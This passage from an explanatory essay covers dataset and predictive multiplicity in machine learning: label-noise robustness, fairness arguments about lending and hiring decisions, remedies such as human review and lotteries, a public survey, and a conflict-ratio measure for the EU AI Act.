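2. Switch labels at random according to these chances. Discard the result if the share of switched labels is too far from the expected share.
3. Train a model on the altered dataset.
4. Repeat until there are enough plausible models.

The share of these models that disagree with the original model about a person is similar to the measure that Meyer and colleagues proposed. Nagaraj and colleagues used this share to choose laboratory experiments in a search for stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement raised the success rate by 10.7% compared with skipping those the model was least confident about.

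In their main study, Nagaraj and colleagues examined how often wrong labels hide a model's mistakes. They used five clinical datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a patient in intensive care will die. They treated the recorded labels as true and switched 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the altered data, either ignoring the errors or applying a standard correction for them. They then counted cases of "regret", in which the developer misjudges whether a prediction is right.

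With 5% of the positive labels switched, regret affected between 2.2% and 3.0% of patients, depending on the dataset. Yet more than 52% of patients were "susceptible" to regret, because anyone with a negative label might have been a positive case. Like the worst-case robustness rate, susceptibility includes everyone an error could affect, however small the chance.

Correcting for errors on average did not remove the problem for individuals, since the developer still could not tell which labels were wrong. With 40% of positive labels switched, the correction cut the error rate of logistic regression on one intensive-care dataset from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stayed at 19.5%.

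On the lung cancer data, with the same amount of error and no correction, 23.4% of the predictions that looked correct were wrong. (The paper defines this figure as a share of all predictions, but it would then exceed the total regret of 19.7%, of which it is a part. A share of the predictions that look correct fits the other results.)

Nagaraj and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a correct noise model. In the clinical study they knew the noise model because they had switched the labels themselves. A hospital using real records would have to estimate how often its doctors miss a diagnosis, and a bad estimate would distort every likelihood. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest assuming a higher error rate to be safe, or accepting datasets whose share of errors is further from the expected share.

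In *Observational Multiplicity*, Erin George, Deanna Needell and Berk Ustun study labels that are correct but could have turned out differently. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan may still default, and the dataset records only what happened. Citing the 2023 paper, they describe this as a variant of dataset multiplicity. They also use the word "regret", but to mean the variance in a person's predicted probability across the sets of outcomes that chance could have produced. To estimate it, they train a model, draw new labels for the same people from its predicted probabilities, retrain the model on those labels, and repeat.

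They applied the method to about 13 million home loans from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, with a model that predicts which borrowers will fall 30 days behind on payments. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which means that chance in the outcomes typically shifted the predicted probability by less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, a typical shift of about 15 points. Borrowers with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret.

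Their analysis of logistic regression also partly supports the suspicion about Oregon. If two groups share no features, the variance of a group's predicted probability is roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of a positive label and n is the group's size. The Oregon data include about 250 Black people and 15,000 White people. If p were 50% for both groups, a new set of outcomes would typically move the prediction by about 3 percentage points for Black people and 0.4 points for White people. Real groups share many features, which would narrow this difference.

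The estimates of regret depend on the first model, because its probabilities generate the new labels. If that model were wrongly certain about everyone, every new set of labels would be identical and the estimated regret would be zero. George and colleagues tested the method on data from a bank's telemarketing, using true probabilities that they had set. The method typically underestimated regret for the people whose regret was highest. The unusual cases in that test came from rare categories of 14 to 80 people, out of more than 41,000.

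New labels drawn in this way also repeat any bias in the original ones, as fresh samples from the same source would. Nagaraj and colleagues' method can allow for such bias, but only if the analyst can specify how often the bias produced a wrong label.

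## What should be done when a decision depends on doubtful data?

A lender that finds a refusal is not robust has to decide whether it can still stand by it. Meyer and colleagues treat this as a matter of procedural fairness, which concerns how someone reached a decision and not only what the decision was. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training data may contain errors or bias, so any dataset in M(D) could be the accurate one.
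2. On at least one of these datasets, the same training procedure produces a model that approves the applicant.
3. The lender cannot show that the recorded dataset is more credible than that one.
4. The refusal therefore depends on which dataset the lender happened to have, and the lender cannot fully justify it to the applicant.

Black and colleagues make a similar argument about equally accurate models, but plausible datasets aren't necessarily equally credible. If the approval requires an unlikely combination of clerical errors, the lender can reasonably reply that its records are probably closer to the truth. That reply fails if the lender knows its records are biased. The company in the salary example already believes that discrimination has lowered some women's pay, so it can't defend an offer by claiming that the recorded salaries are the most credible.

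Another objection to the argument is that any model that learns from data will give some predictions that would change if a few labels changed, as Meyer and colleagues concede. If that alone made a decision unfair, every use of machine learning would be unfair to someone. Meyer and colleagues treat a non-robust prediction as a warning, which is more serious when fewer labels could change the prediction and when more is at stake for the person.

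Black and colleagues find some support for the argument in US credit law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. But they acknowledge that the lender has to explain only the decision. It must justify its method only if it is accused of putting a protected group at a disadvantage by using it. An explanation may also help applicants correct errors in their own credit files, but it is much less useful when the doubtful labels belong to past borrowers, whose records applicants cannot see or dispute.

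### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on calling a selection method arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly overall, as a lending rule does if it is poor at identifying who will repay. Refusing one person who would have repaid does not make a rule arbitrary in this sense, because any rule makes some mistakes. A lender with a poor rule loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to run its business efficiently. Refusing someone because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination, whether or not the decision is also arbitrary.

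This view only partly conflicts with the fairness argument. It implies that an applicant whose refusal depends on clerical errors or chance has no valid complaint. But if the labels are in doubt because past lenders discriminated, the applicant has a complaint that Creel and Hellman would recognise.

They also think that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when many organisations make the same ones. Someone refused by one bank can try another, but if every bank uses the same model, a single flaw can stop that person from borrowing at all. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and a rule that doesn't even serve the banks' own interests has none. Black and colleagues object that US credit laws seem to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has somewhere else to go. Creel and Hellman think a duty to explain decisions has other purposes, such as exposing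 discrimination and showing people what they could improve.

Meyer and colleagues accept the concern about scale and extend it to data. Machine learning relies heavily on benchmark datasets that many developers share, so models from different organisations could inherit the same errors and exclude the same people. Creel and Hellman had already named "different algorithms based on the same data" as a possible cause. The 2023 paper does not show that this happens in lending or hiring, where a company may train on its own records.

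Shared suppliers are a more concrete concern. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues note in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use the recruitment company HireVue. Credit scoring is more varied. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main credit bureaus. That variety gives a refused applicant a chance elsewhere, but the answer can then depend on which bureau a lender uses.

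### What a robust prediction cannot justify

A certificate of robustness covers only the errors in M(D), so it doesn't prove that a decision is fair, though a company might present it as proof. Suppose 100 women do the same job and the company offers newcomers their average recorded salary, $60,000. The analyst assumes that at most one salary is wrong, by up to $10,000. The offer can then change by at most $100, so it is robust by almost any standard. But if the company has underpaid all 100 women by $10,000, the offer should be $70,000, and a newcomer loses $10,000 a year even though the certificate is mathematically correct.

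Some injustices are hard to express as wrong labels. Meyer and colleagues mention women who earn less because they felt unwelcome in science and engineering careers. Their recorded salaries may be accurate for the jobs they hold, and an analyst would have to decide whether M(D) should include the salaries they might have earned in other careers.

### Changing the data or the training

Meyer and colleagues suggest several responses, though the only one they tested was a heavier ridge penalty. The simplest is to document how a dataset was created, which would help analysts decide what errors to include in M(D). Documentation can't identify every wrong label, and however good it is, they expect some unavoidable variation in data collection to remain.

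Black and colleagues recommend documenting the choice of model as well. A lender might require that a model be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have similar rates of correct approvals across demographic groups. It would record its reasons for each condition and the limits on time and money that shaped its search. A lender could do the same for M(D) and record, for instance, why it allowed for errors in 1% of labels and not 5%. Applicants and regulators could then challenge that assumption.

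A developer could also train on a different plausible dataset, if one leads to a fairer model. Meyer and colleagues say that this may not suit every domain and that the developer should consult the people affected. A developer who chooses the fairer of two models trained on the same data can confirm that both are equally accurate on the recorded labels. That check can't show whether a model trained on a different dataset is better, because the recorded labels are themselves in doubt. Fairness alone may also not be enough to choose a dataset. A company can remove a pay gap from its data by raising women's salaries or by lowering men's, and lowering men's would also reduce its wage bill.

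More stable training is easier to test. As the income experiments showed, a heavier ridge penalty can make many more predictions robust while reducing accuracy only slightly. But the penalty does this by making the model respond less to its training labels, including the correct ones, so a prediction that is harder to change isn't necessarily right.

Meyer and colleagues also see promise in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Ensembles reduce predictive multiplicity, but if all the models learn from the same dataset, they can share its errors. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues warn of this risk because collecting new data is often too expensive. They add that training many large models may also be impractical.

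### Deciding the individual case

A lender could instead keep its model but abstain when a prediction is not robust, ignoring the model's answer and passing the case to a person. This is practical if few cases need review. In the mortgage results, though, more than a third of applications would need review if 1% of labels were in doubt, which would remove much of the reason for using a model. The reviewers may also share the bias that made the labels doubtful, especially if they made the earlier lending decisions. Because robustness rates differ between groups, some groups would also face review more often than others.

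Without a reviewer, abstaining can amount to a refusal, since an applicant whose case nobody decides gets no loan. As an alternative, Meyer and colleagues suggest giving each person the most favourable outcome that any plausible dataset supports. They note that a lender's money and an employer's jobs are limited. The policy also gives the lender a reason to admit few doubts about its data, because each dataset it adds to M(D) can increase the number of people it must approve but never reduce it.

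Where there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery is another option. Creel and Hellman favour randomising because it spreads mistakes among more people. Suppose two hiring models are equally accurate and each overlooks a different qualified applicant. If every employer uses the same model, the applicant it overlooks is never shortlisted. If each employer picks one of the two at random, that applicant has a 50% chance of being shortlisted by each employer, and a 97% chance of making at least one shortlist in five applications.

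Black and colleagues would choose the method to fit the setting. A government agency, which has to be consistent, could take a majority vote among good models. A website choosing advertisements could pick a model at random each time. Private lenders could each pick one model at random and keep it, so that they don't all refuse the same people. Each organisation would be making a deliberate choice that it could explain, whereas a developer who keeps the first accurate model may not realise that there were others to choose from.

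Meyer and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would work for datasets. A lender could draw a dataset from M(D), train a model on it and use that model. But M(D) contains no probabilities, so the lender would have to decide how often to draw each dataset. If it drew mostly datasets with a few random errors, someone whose approval requires several particular errors would almost never be approved.

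The last option is not to use machine learning for the task. Meyer and colleagues suggest considering this if robustness is low overall or for some groups, but they give no threshold. The alternative has to be better than the model, which is hard to show using the same doubtful records. A fixed rule, such as a minimum income for a loan, doesn't change when someone corrects an old label, but it may still be a bad rule.

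### What members of the public prefer

Two years later, the three researchers and Yea-Seul Kim of Apple surveyed 358 US adults, as people who might be subject to such decisions, through an online platform (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*). Each person considered one of eight tasks, which ranged from detecting tumours and selecting people for tax audits to upgrading airline seats and removing fake reviews.

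Participants first rated the fairness of using a model for the task. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first model in some cases, and they rated it again. The average fairness rating did not change significantly (p = 0.703, meaning that if the information had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 70% of the time).

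Two small shifts in opposite directions offset each other in the average. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the model's outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether using the model was appropriate rose by 0.13. Researchers had expected the reverse, because they worried more about how decisions were made than about the outcomes.

The result is weaker evidence that people don't mind multiplicity than it may seem. Before giving their first ratings, participants had already read that equally good models can disagree and that this is common. The survey therefore measured only the further effect of hearing that multiplicity applied to a particular task. Participants also didn't learn that their own case depended on the choice of model. Meyer, Kim and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings.

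Participants had much clearer views on what to do when the models disagree. They repeatedly chose between two options, each with either no extra cost or a small one, such as $5 on an airline ticket. When human review was an option, they chose it 79.5% of the time, but they chose randomising only 27.9% of the time it was offered. Giving everyone the unfavourable outcome was the only option about as unpopular as randomising. Training a more complex model was fairly popular, but keeping the original model was not. Participants preferred human review more strongly when the stakes were high.

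Survey participants disliked randomising, even though philosophers often regard lotteries as a fair way to share out something scarce. Meyer, Kim and colleagues suggest that people may expect a learning system to be able to find the best answer, which would make a lottery seem crude, but the survey does not establish the reason. It also didn't ask participants to weigh human review against the delays it would cause if a large share of cases needed it. As a compromise, the researchers propose using ensembles to reduce the number of disputed cases and sending the rest to a person.

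The survey asked about competing models, not competing datasets. People might react differently if they learned that a model's training records could reflect discrimination, because they would then have a reason to think the decision is wrong, not just that it could have been different.

### Individual predictions under the EU AI Act

Human review also needs a way to select cases. Karolin Frohnapfel, Mara Seyfert and colleagues propose one in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, and argue that it would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" and, when appropriate, tell the organisations that use the system how it performs for such persons. Frohnapfel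 and colleagues conclude that accuracy over a whole dataset is not enough.

Their quotations shorten the Act's wording, which in both places is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could therefore argue that reporting accuracy by group is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to select the persons, and that a provider may not know whom its customers will use the system on. They recommend giving customers a tool to check each person as the case arises, but acknowledge that the Act doesn't require customers to use it.

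The tool would calculate a conflict ratio, the share of good models that disagree with the majority about a person. If n₁ models predict yes and n₀ predict no,

conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

If 150 of 200 models return "approve" for an applicant and 50 return "refuse", the ratio is 0.25. It ranges from 0, when all the outputs match, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A lender can calculate it for a new applicant because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Unlike a worst-case test of robustness, it reflects how many models differ, so a single differing output among 200 raises it only from 0 to 0.005.

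The ratio depends on which models the provider trains. In Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiment with synthetic data, half of the test cases came from a region where positive and negative labels were completely mixed. Good models should have split evenly on these cases, but models that all learned from the same sample tended to agree. A provider can rarely collect a fresh sample for each model, but resampling the data it already has may be enough. In the experiment, only 200 models came close to the correct ratios when each learned from 800 records drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the original 8,000.

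They found the same pattern when predicting whether someone had a job from US census survey data. For each method they trained 253 decision trees with varied settings. Training every tree on the same 7,000 records revealed the fewest conflicts. Redrawing the records or adding small random errors to the features revealed more. In these experiments they counted any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy as good, which is a generous margin. A lender could reasonably reply that it had no reason to consider a model that much less accurate than its own.

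Redrawing records doesn't correct a bias that runs through all of them, so an applicant with a conflict ratio of zero could still receive a different answer from a model trained on data without that bias. A ratio of zero can also mean that the provider trained too few models or varied them too little. So a high ratio is a good reason to send a case to a person, but a low one doesn't show that the data are reliable.

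In their paper, published in June 2026, Frohnapfel and colleagues expected most duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which its law database EUR-Lex lists as in force. The civil-society project CADE reports in *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys. Frohnapfel and colleagues expect technical standards to determine in practice how providers must measure performance. Those standards were unfinished when the paper appeared, and it was unclear whether they would cover individuals.
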